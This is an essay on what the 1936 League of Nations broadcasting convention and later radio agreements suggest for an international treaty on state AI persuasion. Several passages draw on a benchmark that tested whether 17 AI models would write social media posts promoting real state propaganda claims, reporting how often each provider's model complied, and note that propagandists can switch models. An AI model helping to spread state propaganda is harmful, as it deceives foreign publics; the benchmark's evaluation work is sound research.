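# What past treaties on hostile broadcasting suggest about international limits on AI persuasion

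## What would a treaty on hostile broadcasting or AI persuasion have to settle?

International broadcasting is radio or television that a station in one country aims at audiences in another. Governments took it up in the 1920s and soon tried to restrain one another's use of it, most ambitiously in a 1936 convention sponsored by the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Later, pairs of governments exchanged promises, and states agreed on rules against jamming and negotiated at length over satellite television. States can now also use AI models to influence foreign audiences. These models can write persuasive material in dozens of languages at almost no cost per message, and experiments have found that it can change people's attitudes. Negotiators of a treaty to limit governments' use of such models on one another's publics would face most of the problems that the negotiators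 on broadcasting faced.

### The terms

Propaganda is communication meant to shape an audience's attitudes for the sender's purposes, whether its content is true or false. In everyday speech the word implies lying, but lawyers have usually defined it without reference to truth. *Jamming the Stations* (Schenone, 1984), a law review comment on radio interference, borrows a definition from the political scientist Terence Qualter that depends on a deliberate attempt to "form, control or alter the attitudes of other groups". For example, the message that Ukraine cannot win its war, which is common in Russian campaigns, is propaganda even though it is a prediction that nobody can yet prove false.

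That example comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), an ongoing test of whether AI models will help to spread state propaganda. The paper studies influence operations, which are coordinated efforts by one state to shape opinion in another, openly or covertly. An operation consists of the outlets, websites, accounts and staff that put propaganda in front of people. The Moscow-based Pravda network, for example, runs some 150 web domains and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

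An overt operation names its sponsor. Listeners to Voice of America, for example, know that it is the United States government's official broadcaster. A covert operation hides its state sponsor, as when a foreign ministry pays for a news site disguised as a local paper. In what the former CIA officer Philip Agee called "grey" propaganda, a private-looking organisation issues a government's material as its own. This is also covert, because the audience never learns who the sponsor is.

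AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change people's beliefs or behaviour, by conversation or by generated content. During the conflict of 2025–2026 with the United States and Israel, Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated Iran's military strength. The term also covers uses that involve no state, such as a health charity's chatbot that talks smokers into quitting, and a treaty would have to allow that chatbot.

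Jamming means transmitting on a frequency to stop people from receiving someone else's broadcast. In September 1983, the Soviet Union used it to try to drown out foreign radio reports that a Soviet interceptor had shot down a Korean airliner. Receiving states use jamming to block propaganda, and treaties have had to deal with both the propaganda and the jamming.

### How a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the agreement is called. The Convention covers only treaties made after it came into force in 1980. Older treaties fall under customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

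Joining a multilateral treaty, one among three or more states, usually takes two steps. A government first signs, which normally obliges it only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It then agrees to be bound by ratifying, which means depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) points out that a vote in the national parliament does not replace this deposit. There is generally no deadline, so a state can sign and never ratify. The treaty must also enter into force, and its drafters decide how many states, or which ones, have to join first. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state on a fixed list, so any one of them can block it.

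A treaty in force binds only its parties. They must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to. This last rule matters more for speech than for most subjects. A government whose constitution protects publishers has to deal with the conflict before it ratifies a ban on hostile propaganda, because it would still be in breach if its courts blocked enforcement.

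States usually exempt themselves from part of a treaty by making a reservation, a statement on joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. A treaty may prohibit reservations. If the treaty doesn't mention them, the Vienna Convention permits any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a party that doesn't object within twelve months is considered to have accepted it. Reservations are also reciprocal, so if one state exempts its private radio stations, the parties that accept the exemption have no obligation to that state regarding their own private stations. Reservations can help a treaty gain many members, but they can also remove much of its content.

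Denunciation is formal withdrawal from a treaty. Many treaties fix the notice a departing state must give, which can be as short as the three months required by one of the UN's human rights protocols. If a treaty has no such clause, a state may leave with the consent of all the parties. Without that consent, it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and then give at least a year's notice.

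Unlike a treaty, a resolution of the UN General Assembly is generally a recommendation, made under Article 10 of the UN Charter. States do not ratify resolutions, and a state that ignores one does not break the law by doing so. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student simulations, estimates that roughly 80% of resolutions pass by consensus and explains that governments are less likely to carry out a recommendation they voted against. Resolutions can still carry legal weight. *The Legal Value of the United Nations General Assembly's Resolutions* (Bui, 2025) reviews the rulings of the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that resolutions "may sometimes have normative value", meaning that they can serve as evidence that states already regard a rule as law. Resolutions on the UN's own budget and internal affairs are binding.

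States can also make political commitments, which they do not intend to be legally binding. These may work well, but no court will enforce them. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, a state also cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. Because the UN publishes the treaties it registers, two governments that secretly agreed to stay out of each other's elections could not rely on that agreement before the Court.

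### Two principles that collide

In every proposal in this field, a state's claim to control what reaches its population conflicts with people's claim to receive information across borders.

The state's claim rests on sovereignty. Schenone traces the claim to the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, which equated sovereignty with independence and with the power to keep other states out. Telecommunications law also starts from sovereignty. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) administers the treaty rules on radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and its constitution opens by recognising "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication".

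At its strongest, the sovereignty argument is about self-government. The people of a country settle their affairs by arguing with one another, and they live with the result. A foreign government that joins in has its own interests, doesn't answer to the audience and bears few of the consequences. On this view, it hardly matters whether its broadcasts are true. Elected governments can make this argument as well as dictators. Quelle and colleagues describe Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations that set out to weaken democratic institutions and manipulate political debate, and an elected government that objects to them is making a sovereignty claim.

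Schenone thinks sovereignty fails as a defence of jamming, for two reasons. Radio waves, unlike aircraft, cannot turn back at a frontier, so the intrusion is often unintended. Jamming signals also cross frontiers, so a state that jams in the name of sovereignty violates its neighbour's. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a station that broadcasts for hours a day in a neighbouring country's language is reaching that country deliberately, and a sender on the internet can choose its audience much more precisely. The second is a good argument against jamming, but it does not show that the original broadcast was acceptable.

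Sovereignty conflicts with the free flow of information, the principle that people may receive information across borders without government permission. Its classic text is Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information "through any media and regardless of frontiers". Schenone reads the article as protecting both the station's right to broadcast and the listener's right to hear without interference.

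The best argument for the free flow of information is that it protects listeners from censorship by their own governments. A government that controls both the domestic press and what comes in from abroad decides alone what its citizens can know about it, and it has every reason to call unwelcome news propaganda. People living under such a government have the greatest need for foreign stations, which their rulers are especially keen to silence. If governments may block lies, they can in practice block anything they call a lie, so it is safer to let people hear everything and judge for themselves.

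The Declaration's legal force is weaker than its language, because it is itself a General Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, and the Soviet Union and its allies abstained when the Assembly adopted it. Schenone suggests that the Declaration may nevertheless have become customary law, or that it may spell out the human rights duties in the UN Charter, which is a treaty. For the first argument Schenone relies on *Filartiga*, a 1980 ruling by an American appeals court, but that case concerned torture, on which states agree far more, at least on paper, than they do on foreign radio. A firmer basis is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, which also guarantees freedom of information.

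Diplomats have tended to write both principles down without resolving the conflict between them. The preamble to the ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* fully recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications, and also commits members to respect their human rights obligations in applying the rules, but it does not rank the two. Distinguishing overt from covert operations eases the conflict a little. A right to receive information plainly covers a foreign station that gives its name, but it covers a fake local newspaper less well, because the sender hides who is speaking, which is the fact a reader would most want to know.

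### Four questions for any agreement

Any agreement must specify what conduct it forbids, whom it binds, how to detect a breach and what happens after one. A weak provision on any of these can make the others ineffective.

Negotiators usually begin by deciding what conduct to forbid. Definitions based on content can cover an alarming range of speech, though they are tempting to use. Schenone lists subversive propaganda, which urges people to change their government; defamatory propaganda, which insults a foreign nation; and propaganda for war. "Subversive" fits a call to riot, but it could also fit a sober report of a rigged election, since some news can set off unrest however neutrally it is read. Defamation can also be read broadly, as when an English court convicted Lord Gordon in 1787 of defaming Marie Antoinette.

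A ban on falsehood looks safer. It would cover the story Russian operations spread about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine buying a former retreat of Hitler's, but not the claim that Ukraine cannot win. Quelle and colleagues needed five labels to sort the claims they collected: true, false, mixed, misleading and unverifiable. The alternative is to forbid a method, such as hiding the sponsor or using chatbots to persuade foreign voters, whatever the message. The parties would then not have to rule on truth, but lies told openly under the sponsor's name would remain legal.

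A treaty would have to settle who must obey it, which is difficult because treaties bind states and much of the world's media is private. Schenone counts "private propaganda" as a separate danger, since the country that receives it may mistake it for the work of a government. A treaty can reach private operators only by requiring each party to control those under its jurisdiction, and constitutional protections for speech hinder that. If the treaty covers only states, governments can hand the work to contractors and friendly media owners.

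With AI, private companies also make the tools, and they differ widely in what they allow. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models from eight providers to write social media posts promoting claims from real operations. A model from the French company Mistral avoided repeating or strengthening the claim in 9.3% of its responses, the lowest share, while one from Anthropic did so in 91.0%, the highest. If one company's model refuses, a propagandist can try another. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, make this even easier because anyone with suitable hardware can run one privately.

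Detecting an operation means noticing it and attributing it to the state or organisation behind it. Both are easy with an overt radio station, which broadcasts openly and identifies itself. A covert operation hides who is behind it, even when everyone can see its output. Denial is an old tactic, and Schenone notes that disputes over deliberate radio interference have often failed because the offending station would not admit what it was doing. The monitoring system behind *InfoOps Bench* takes in about a million items a week, but only from outlets and accounts that investigators have already tied to a state, so it cannot measure what they have missed. Other treaties include ways to check compliance. Many disarmament agreements require monitoring and reporting, and many human rights treaties have independent committees to oversee them. Negotiators would have to find some equivalent for persuasion.

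A treaty would also have to settle what happens when a party breaks it. It may send disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, or set up its own procedure for parties that fail to comply, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does. If it has no such provisions, the default rules of the Vienna Convention apply. After a material breach of a two-party treaty, the other party may suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend its own obligations towards the offender.

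Permission to respond in kind is an odd remedy for propaganda. It might deter a government that fears foreign messages at home, but it would do little to deter one that already blocks them, and it is of little use to a democracy that doesn't want to run fake newspapers abroad. States without a better remedy have jammed the broadcasts they disliked. Schenone blames the persistence of jamming largely on telecommunications treaties that prohibited it without an effective sanction.

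## What did the 1936 broadcasting convention require, and what became of it?

The League of Nations' convention on broadcasting was the first treaty to oblige states to restrict speech to protect international peace. A conference in Geneva adopted it in September 1936, and it still binds 29 states, though no government is known to have enforced it against another. Britain and France joined in the 1930s, but the Soviet Union did not. By the end of 1985, the Soviet Union had joined, France had left, and Britain had given notice that it would leave.

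### From the press to the radio

The convention grew out of what League delegates called moral disarmament, the idea that governments would never give up weapons while newspapers taught people to hate their neighbours. In 1925 the League's Assembly unanimously passed a resolution applying this idea to the press, which Nordenstreng and Seppä believe was its first on the mass media (*The League of Nations and the Mass Media*, 1986). Agreement became harder when proposals called for action on content. In 1927 press experts from 38 countries met in Geneva and unanimously appealed to newspapers to combat hatred between nations. But a second resolution received two votes against, even though it only asked newspapers and news agencies to take "stringent measures" against distorted news.

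In April 1931 Sweden suggested that states promise to suppress propaganda designed to prevent the peaceful settlement of a crisis, "so far as their national laws permit". The committee that considered the clause broadly agreed with it but left it out because national press laws differed too much. Poland went further in a memorandum that September, proposing punishment for people who wrote false reports, a right of reply and an international tribunal to discipline journalists. A committee of the World Disarmament Conference took up the subject in 1932, but Nordenstreng and Seppä found that it never properly dealt with the press.

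Radio was more promising, probably because most European stations either belonged to a government or needed a licence from one. A government could make rules for them without confronting a free press. The League's Institute of Intellectual Co-operation, a Paris body concerned with education and culture, drafted an agreement. According to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, explained early in 1934 that the League's Council had decided to send the draft to governments. The Council then called the 1936 conference.

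### What the parties promised

The *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937) has fifteen articles, and the first seven contain its main provisions.

Article 1 requires each party to prohibit, and stop without delay, any transmission from its territory that is "to the detriment of good international understanding" and incites people anywhere to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security" of a party's territory. The test is the character of the transmission. The article mentions neither truth nor intention, so even an accurate broadcast can violate it. It also protects a party's internal order however bad that order is.

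Article 2 covers incitement to war against another party, or to acts likely to lead to war.

Article 3 imposes two duties concerning false statements. A party must prohibit incorrect statements likely to harm good international understanding if the people responsible for the broadcast know, or ought to know, that they are incorrect. An honest mistake is therefore not a breach in itself, but the party must also ensure that stations correct any harmful error as soon as possible and by the most effective means, even if the error came to light only after the broadcast.

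Article 4 requires the parties to ensure, especially in a crisis, that the people responsible for the news their stations broadcast about international relations have verified it, using "all means within their power". The rule covers how stations check news, so a station that broadcast an unchecked rumour would fall short of it even if the rumour turned out to be true.

Article 5 is the only article devoted entirely to promoting goodwill. Each party must, on request, supply material of its choice to help foreign stations explain that party's civilisation, living conditions and contribution to peace.

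Article 6 requires governments to turn these promises into domestic rules. They must issue instructions to the stations they run. For other stations, they must write suitable clauses into a national broadcaster's charter, a company's concession or the rules for private stations, and make sure the stations obey. Because stations needed permission to transmit, the drafters could reach private speakers through the terms of that permission, which Sweden's proposal on the press had failed to do.

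Article 7 covers disputes. The parties first try diplomacy, then any dispute-settlement procedure they have already agreed on. If they have none, they must go to arbitration or to court. If they cannot agree on a tribunal, either can take the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era predecessor of the International Court of Justice, provided both have accepted the protocol on the Court's statute. Otherwise an arbitral tribunal decides. Before any of this, they may jointly ask the International Committee on Intellectual Co-operation, the League's advisory body on cultural matters, to help.

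None of the fifteen articles creates a body to listen to broadcasts, receive complaints or collect reports from the parties. The conference added seven nonbinding recommendations, which appear in the League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936). In one, it asked the parties to help each other find and close clandestine transmitters. In another, it asked the Committee on Intellectual Co-operation to appoint a small panel for disputes, which would include broadcasting experts and report within six weeks. The panel could act only if both sides agreed to use it.

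The lack of inspectors did not matter much for Articles 1 and 2, because anyone with a receiver and a translator could record what a foreign station broadcast. Compliance with Articles 3 and 4 depended on what the station's staff knew and had checked. The evidence for that would be in the station's own files, which the convention gave nobody a right to see.

### One broadcast, article by article

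Suppose two neighbouring countries, Northland and Southland, are both parties to the convention, and a private station in Northland broadcasts every night in Southland's language. One evening it reports that Southland's government has sold 200,000 tonnes of grain abroad during a food shortage, and a commentator urges the dockers not to load it. The sale is real, but the amount was 120,000 tonnes, a figure Southland keeps secret. The dockers walk out, fighting breaks out at the port, and Southland protests.

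Under Article 1, the two governments will first disagree about whether a strike is incompatible with internal order. If strikes are illegal in Southland, its government will say that a strike is incompatible. On that view, Southland's criminal law decides what a station in Northland may broadcast, and the treaty protects a repressive neighbour more than a liberal one. It is also unclear how much depends on the commentator, since the dockers might have walked out on hearing the news of the sale alone. The convention does not explain whether a report can be "of such a character as to incite" just because it makes people angry.

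The phrase "good international understanding" doesn't settle the dispute. Southland will point out that relations between the two countries have become worse. Northland can reply that Southlanders now understand their own grain trade better, and that no state promised to please foreign governments. The text supports either reading, since it defines neither the phrase nor the harm. If the phrase means friendly relations between governments, almost any unwelcome news will damage them, so the condition excludes very little from Article 1. If it means accurate knowledge of other peoples, some incitement would fall outside Article 1, which the drafters can hardly have wanted.

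The conference's guidance was also open to dispute. According to one recommendation, the convention imposes obligations only for acts "of an obviously serious nature". Southland would say that a riot is serious, and Northland would reply that the article is about the seriousness of the broadcast.

Suppose the commentator adds that the grain is paying for guns and that Northland would be wise to act before they arrive. This may be incitement to "acts likely to lead" to war under Article 2. It may also be an opinion about defence that a member of Northland's parliament could express in a speech, and the station would broadcast the same words if it reported the speech.

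The wrong tonnage falls under Article 3. The station didn't know the true figure, so the case depends on whether it ought to have known. Northland will argue that nobody outside Southland's trade ministry could have known, and Southland will argue that a station shouldn't broadcast a number it can't check. Once Southland publishes the real figure, Northland has to ensure a correction if it believes Southland. The correction would not satisfy Southland, because its real complaint is that the sale became public, which Article 3 doesn't cover.

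Article 4 requires a station to verify its story by all means within its power, but a station with two journalists has very few means. The British government saw this problem before it ratified the convention. In a circular to colonial governors, William Ormsby Gore (1937), the Colonial Secretary, admitted that a colonial station could not normally verify its news, because it relayed BBC bulletins or bought reports from agencies such as Reuters. He assumed that the BBC had already checked its own news, and expected that other sources would cause no great difficulty in practice. The circular, which survives in a Falkland Islands file titled *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, also describes the convention's obligations as "not altogether clear".

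Under Article 6, Northland should have put a clause covering the convention's obligations in the station's licence. If it did, it must enforce the clause, and it will breach the convention if its courts strike the clause down as censorship.

Southland can take Northland to court under Article 7, but only after diplomacy has failed, and a judgment might come years after the strike. In the meantime, the station broadcasts every night and the convention offers Southland no remedy. Several signatories noticed this gap.

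### The right to stop a broadcast at the receiving end

Belgium signed with a declaration that the convention did not affect a country's right to jam "improper transmissions" from abroad, to the extent that international law recognised such a right. Spain, where civil war had begun two months earlier, reserved the right to use "all possible means" against propaganda that broke the convention and threatened order in Spain, if the treaty's procedure was too slow. The Soviet Union declared that it could take reciprocal measures while a dispute was pending, and that the convention should create no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations.

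The Belgian declaration mattered most. According to a later British circular in the Falkland Islands file, the conference accepted it as an "agreed interpretation" that applied to every party. The convention thus required states to stop hostile broadcasts at the transmitter. It did not settle whether other states had a right to jam those broadcasts, but it did not remove any such right.

The British government read the prohibitions narrowly. In July 1937 a member of Parliament asked whether the convention would prevent Britain from broadcasting counter-propaganda in foreign languages to countries that had not signed. According to Hansard (1937), Viscount Cranborne, the junior minister who had signed for Britain, replied that the convention did not prohibit foreign-language broadcasts and that its main promises applied only between signatories. He said the only articles that might affect other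 countries were 3 and 4, and these did "not affect the right of propaganda" but just ruled out falsehoods on questions of fact.

Cranborne's reading fits the text, and on that reading the convention required little of a broadcaster that kept to the facts. A station could choose its facts, slant them and broadcast them to another country's citizens every evening. The broadcasters' own international union had been stricter. In a rule quoted in Hansard (1936), it told its members to avoid systematic programmes for listeners in another country once that country's broadcasters had protested. The conference only recommended "particular vigilance" over broadcasts in foreign languages.

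### Who joined and who stayed out

Thirty-seven governments sent delegates to Geneva, but Germany, Japan and the United States did not. Germany and Japan had announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League. The usual explanation for the American absence is that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would have made it very hard for the US government to enforce Articles 1 and 3 against private stations.

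Italy took part until 22 September, the day before the signing, when its chief delegate, Giuseppe De Michelis, wrote to the conference's president that the delegation was "no longer able to take part". He wrote warmly, describing the work as about to succeed and hoping for as many accessions as possible, but gave no reason for leaving. Italy had invaded Ethiopia the year before and was in open conflict with the League over it, so it may have withdrawn for reasons unrelated to radio. This is an inference, since De Michelis did not mention Ethiopia.

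*Influence of Radio* (1936), a wire report in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, reported 18 signatures two days after the conference and noted that Hungary had withheld its signature. By the deadline of 1 May 1937 there were 28. Poland sent a delegate but never signed, although its memorandum had done much to start the process.

The United Nations' depositary record, *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, lists thirteen signatories that have never ratified, including Belgium and Spain, despite their careful declarations. The convention was to enter into force sixty days after the sixth ratification or accession. South Africa provided the sixth on 1 February 1938, so the convention took effect on 2 April. Five of the first six parties belonged to the British Empire and Commonwealth (Australia, India, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and South Africa),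 and the other was Denmark. These governments were unlikely to incite revolt against one another, so in its first weeks the treaty bound almost no government that needed restraining.

The convention did not apply to a colony unless the governing state declared that it did. Ormsby Gore wanted Britain to include even colonies with no radio station. He argued that such a colony would take on no real duties and might gain protection against foreign broadcasts that incited its people to disorder. Foreign governments might also suspect Britain of keeping a loophole for itself if it left colonies out. In July 1939 Britain extended the convention to several dozen territories, from Aden to Zanzibar. In these territories "internal order" meant colonial rule, so Article 1 obliged other parties to keep calls to overthrow it off the air.

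### 1938 and 1939

By the outbreak of war in September 1939, the convention had twenty parties, not counting dependent territories. They did not include Germany and Italy, the states whose broadcasts most alarmed them. Two days before the convention entered into force, a member of Parliament asked the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, whether either country had given reasons for claiming exemption. The reply was that neither had signed, so the question did not arise (Hansard, 1938).

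Broadcasting to foreign audiences grew in these years. Britain was a party to the convention, and the BBC opened an Arabic service in January 1938 and added bulletins in German, Italian and French that September. This was consistent with Cranborne's reading, as long as the bulletins were accurate. According to a review of Simon Potter's *Wireless Internationalism and Distant Listening* (2020), a history that concentrates on Britain, early hopes that radio would bring peoples together gave way in this period to the pursuit of national agendas abroad. Some governments also bargained directly with particular neighbours to get them to tone down their broadcasts.

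There is no good evidence that the convention led any party to take a programme off the air or order a correction. It may have had some quiet effect, since editors who drop an item rarely write down why. Article 7, on disputes, seems never to have been used. The judgments of the Permanent Court and its successor include no case under the convention. Governments could have arbitrated privately or asked the Committee on Intellectual Co-operation for help, but no such case has come to light.

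### The revival of 1954

The League dissolved itself in 1946, and the UN Secretary-General took custody of its treaties. The convention was still in force, but some of the bodies it relied on no longer existed. On 17 December 1954 the General Assembly adopted resolution 841, which called the convention "an important element in the field of freedom of information". The Assembly asked the parties whether they wanted the UN to take over the League's functions under the convention, and told the Secretary-General to draft a protocol, a supplementary treaty amending the convention.

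The Secretary-General sent out the draft in August 1955. Much of it consisted of routine updates, such as replacing the Permanent Court with the International Court of Justice. It also added two articles. Under Article 2A, the parties would promise to refrain from "unfair attacks or slanders against other peoples" and to report facts "truly and objectively". Under Article 5A, they would promise not to interfere with the reception of foreign broadcasts in their own territory.

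Article 2A would have forbidden more content, in terms even vaguer than those of 1936, since a government can call any criticism unfair. Article 5A, by contrast, would have given listeners a protection that the original lacked, but it would have taken away jamming, the remedy that the Belgian interpretation had preserved. Under the combined text, a state that received an inflammatory broadcast could have complained to the sender or eventually gone to court, but could not have jammed it.

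Britain objected to this. A confidential circular to colonial governments in November 1957, also in the Falkland Islands file, explains that the Belgian interpretation had protected Britain's position on interfering with improper broadcasts and would probably not extend to the new article. Officials considered asking for a new agreed interpretation but doubted that they could get one by post. If Britain announced its own, others could object to it as a reservation, or it would bind nobody else. They decided to propose an amendment under which the promise not to interfere would apply only if the broadcasts did not violate Article 1, on incitement against internal order. The governor of the Falklands replied that the protocol was acceptable on that condition.

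A government that thought of itself as a defender of free broadcasting thus wanted to keep a right to jam. Its reason was much the same as Spain's in 1936, that some broadcasts threaten order at home and a treaty's procedures are too slow to stop them. The amendment would also have let the receiving government make its own initial decision about whether a broadcast broke Article 1. The protocol attracted little support and never came into force, so the 1936 text remains unchanged.

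### The Soviet bloc joins and Western states leave

For some years only a few states joined. Malta, Cameroon and Mauritius confirmed after independence that they would stay bound by what Britain or France had accepted for them. Laos and the Holy See acceded, as did Bulgaria in 1972. Then the Soviet Union decided to ratify the convention it had signed 46 years before. In a written answer (Hansard, 1982), the minister Lord Belstead cited a report of 21 September 1982 by the Soviet news agency TASS that the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet had approved the ratification. The UN received the ratification document on 28 October and recorded it on 3 February 1983, after a period for objections.

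Five allies followed, and four Western parties gave notice that they were leaving. The UN recorded receiving each document on the following dates.

| Date | State | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 1982 | Netherlands | Denunciation |
| 28 October 1982 | Soviet Union | Ratification |
| 13 April 1984 | France | Denunciation |
| 17 May 1984 | Hungary | Accession |
| 31 July 1984 | Afghanistan | Accession |
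| 30 August 1984 | East Germany | Accession |
| 18 September 1984 | Czechoslovakia | Ratification |
| 17 May 1985 | Australia | Denunciation |
| 10 July 1985 | Mongolia | Accession |
| 24 July 1985 | United Kingdom | Denunciation |

All six joining states, like Bulgaria before them, made a reservation against Article 7. They would accept arbitration or a court only if every party to the dispute agreed in each case. Bulgaria added that it would treat any judgment reached without its consent as void. The Soviet Union also declared that it kept the right to "take any measures to preserve its interests", both if other states broke the convention and if "any other actions" encroached on those interests. Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Mongolia made similar declarations.

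The convention never had inspectors, and compulsory settlement of disputes was its only means of enforcement. The reservation allowed a Soviet ally to accuse a Western station of incitement without any risk that a judge would examine the accusation, and the declaration allowed it to then respond as it liked. Hansard (1982) records that in November 1982, less than three weeks after the Soviet document reached the UN, the Foreign Office minister Cranley Onslow told Parliament that the Soviet Union was still jamming the BBC's Russian and Polish services.

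Britain is the only state whose objections appear in the record. It refused to accept the reservations of Bulgaria, the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany. It also warned that the Soviet declaration about "any measures" would be incompatible with the convention's object and purpose if it was meant to alter the treaty's legal effect. But each time, Britain said the convention would still be in force between it and the state concerned. An objection of that kind does not restore the clause that a reservation excludes, so Britain still could not have taken the Soviet Union to court.

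Of the four states that left, only France has a reason on record. France wrote in its notice that its broadcasting, as reorganised by a law of 29 July 1982, did "not appear to be compatible" with the convention. That law ended the state's monopoly over programmes. The incompatibility was presumably with Article 6, which requires a government to answer for what private stations broadcast, although the summary in the UN record does not name an article. France also seems to have left without the year's notice that Article 13 requires. The United Nations' treaty series for 1984 lists its denunciation as taking effect on the day it arrived, whereas the Dutch departure took effect a year after notice.

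No reasons are on record for the withdrawals of the Netherlands, Australia or the United Kingdom. The obvious guess is that they did not want to be bound by a rule against incitement that the Soviet Union could invoke against their stations. The British evidence fits this guess, since Britain objected to Soviet-bloc reservations three times between December 1983 and December 1984 and was still protesting about jamming in May 1985, two months before it gave notice. Hansard (1985) records that the minister Tim Renton based the May protest on the ITU's convention and the Helsinki Final Act, the political agreement of 1975 between the Soviet bloc and the West. The 1936 convention would have helped him little, because it gave listeners no right to receive broadcasts and, under the Belgian interpretation, did not restrict jamming.

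The guess explains less well why other Western parties stayed. These included Denmark, Norway and Luxembourg, which belonged to NATO, and Sweden, Switzerland, Ireland and New Zealand, which had free presses. It is also unclear why the Netherlands left. It gave notice nineteen days after the TASS report and eighteen days before the Soviet document reached the UN. It may have been reacting to the news from Moscow or acting for domestic reasons, as France says of its own decision. Fear that the Soviet Union would use the treaty probably mattered in London, but the documents do not prove it even there.

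### Who is still bound

The last state to join was Liberia, in 2005. Counting the parties in the UN record, and leaving out Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which no longer exist, gives 29:

- In Europe: Bulgaria, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, the Holy See, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland.
- In Africa: Cameroon, Egypt, Liberia, Mauritius, South Africa and Zimbabwe.
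- In the Americas: Brazil, Chile, El Salvador and Guatemala.
- In Asia and the Pacific: Afghanistan, India, Laos, Mongolia and New Zealand.

The United States, China, Germany, Japan, Italy and Iran have never been parties.

Some of these treaty relations could in theory matter today. Estonia, Latvia and Finland share borders with Russia, and all four are parties. A Russian station that urged Latvia's Russian-speakers to riot would break Article 1 on almost any reading. Latvia could complain, but the Soviet reservation against Article 7 is still recorded under Russia's name, so no court could hear the case unless Russia agreed. Mongolia and Czechoslovakia withdrew similar reservations in 1990 and 1991. Ukraine is not a party, so Articles 1 and 2 do not protect it. It could at most point to Article 3, whose ban on known falsehoods is not limited to statements about other parties, but only a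 party could bring the dispute.

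## Did narrower promises between governments or broadcasters work better?

Narrower promises did somewhat better than the 1936 convention, but the only restraint that historians have described in any detail, between Germany and Poland, lasted just a few years. Two governments could agree to stop hostile broadcasts in return for something else they wanted, such as diplomatic recognition or a quiet border. Such a trade is hard to arrange among twenty governments. However, the two-government promises were about as vague as the convention's and lasted no longer than the friendly relations that had produced them.

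### The broadcasters' union

European broadcasters founded the International Broadcasting Union in April 1925, mainly to stop their stations from interfering with one another. In its first year, the Union also passed resolutions urging broadcasters and governments to take every precaution against programmes that could harm international relations. The members reinforced these with a "Gentlemen's Agreement" that rested on honour alone, according to *The Political Use of the Radio* (Grandin, 1939), a study based on more than a year of listening to foreign stations.

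The Union's members had practical reasons to stay on good terms. Europe had only about a hundred medium wavelengths for several hundred stations, so each broadcaster depended on its neighbours to keep to their own frequency and power. Members also wanted to broadcast one another's concerts. In 1937 they carried out 2,737 international relays.

The promise about content worked less well. The German network belonged to the Union from the start, yet in the late 1920s its Breslau station regularly criticised Poland to listeners on the Polish side of the border. The Union could pass on a protest, but it probably could not risk expelling a large member, because that member would have kept transmitting with no duty to cooperate on wavelengths. Grandin wrote that by 1939 the Union had stopped dealing with political broadcasts and regarded them as a matter for governments. It dissolved in 1950, discredited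 because it had been under German control during the war.

### Germany and Poland

German and Polish broadcasters quarrelled mostly over Upper Silesia, an industrial region that the two countries had divided after the First World War. *The German Broadcasting Corporation (Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft) and Poland (1923–1939)* (Fikus, 2020) describes how the Breslau station called for a peaceful revision of the border and blamed the division for making people poorer. For some time it was the only station that listeners in Polish Upper Silesia could receive. In December 1927 Polish Radio opened a station in Katowice, one of the most powerful in that part of Europe, which Germans across the border could hear easily. After that, Breslau and Berlin also had programmes to complain about.

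According to Grandin, the immediate cause of an agreement between Germany and Poland was jokes told on the air by two clowns in a German circus, which led the Polish government to protest officially. On 31 March 1931 the two sides agreed to keep unfriendly material off the air. Grandin calls the result a "radio non-aggression pact" between the two countries, but Fikus, who worked from German archives, identifies the signatories as Polish Radio and the German network. If Fikus is right, this was not a treaty, although the German government was closely tied to the network because its post office held 51% of it.

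Each party promised to do everything in its power to ensure that its programmes did not compromise "the spirit of co-operation and good understanding". Each kept the right to "a certain amount of positive propaganda" about its own country, as long as it did not offend the national feelings of the other's listeners. Both were to take special care with programmes in the other's language. Even an accurate talk about poverty in Upper Silesia could therefore break the agreement if it offended those listeners. In return for its restraint, each side received the same from the other.

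Fikus believes that the 1931 agreement changed the character of broadcasting along the border, and gives much of the credit to Zygmunt Chamiec, the first director of Polish Radio, who had been telling editors to hold back. But Fikus doesn't count programmes or compare scripts. Fikus also cites a Polish newspaper article from May 1933 as a sign of irritation at constant German attacks, so the agreement's effect may have been brief.

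German-Polish relations improved much more after Hitler came to power, because he hoped to win Poland over for a campaign against the Soviet Union. The two governments signed a declaration of non-aggression in January 1934 and a press agreement in February, under which they would review radio programmes and remove sensitive material as far as possible. In October Chamiec and the German network's programme director, Eugen Hadamovsky, signed a detailed agreement between the broadcasters. It let each country's reporters record and broadcast live from the other without restriction. Each network would also put one journalist, chosen by the other network, in charge of programmes about the neighbouring country.

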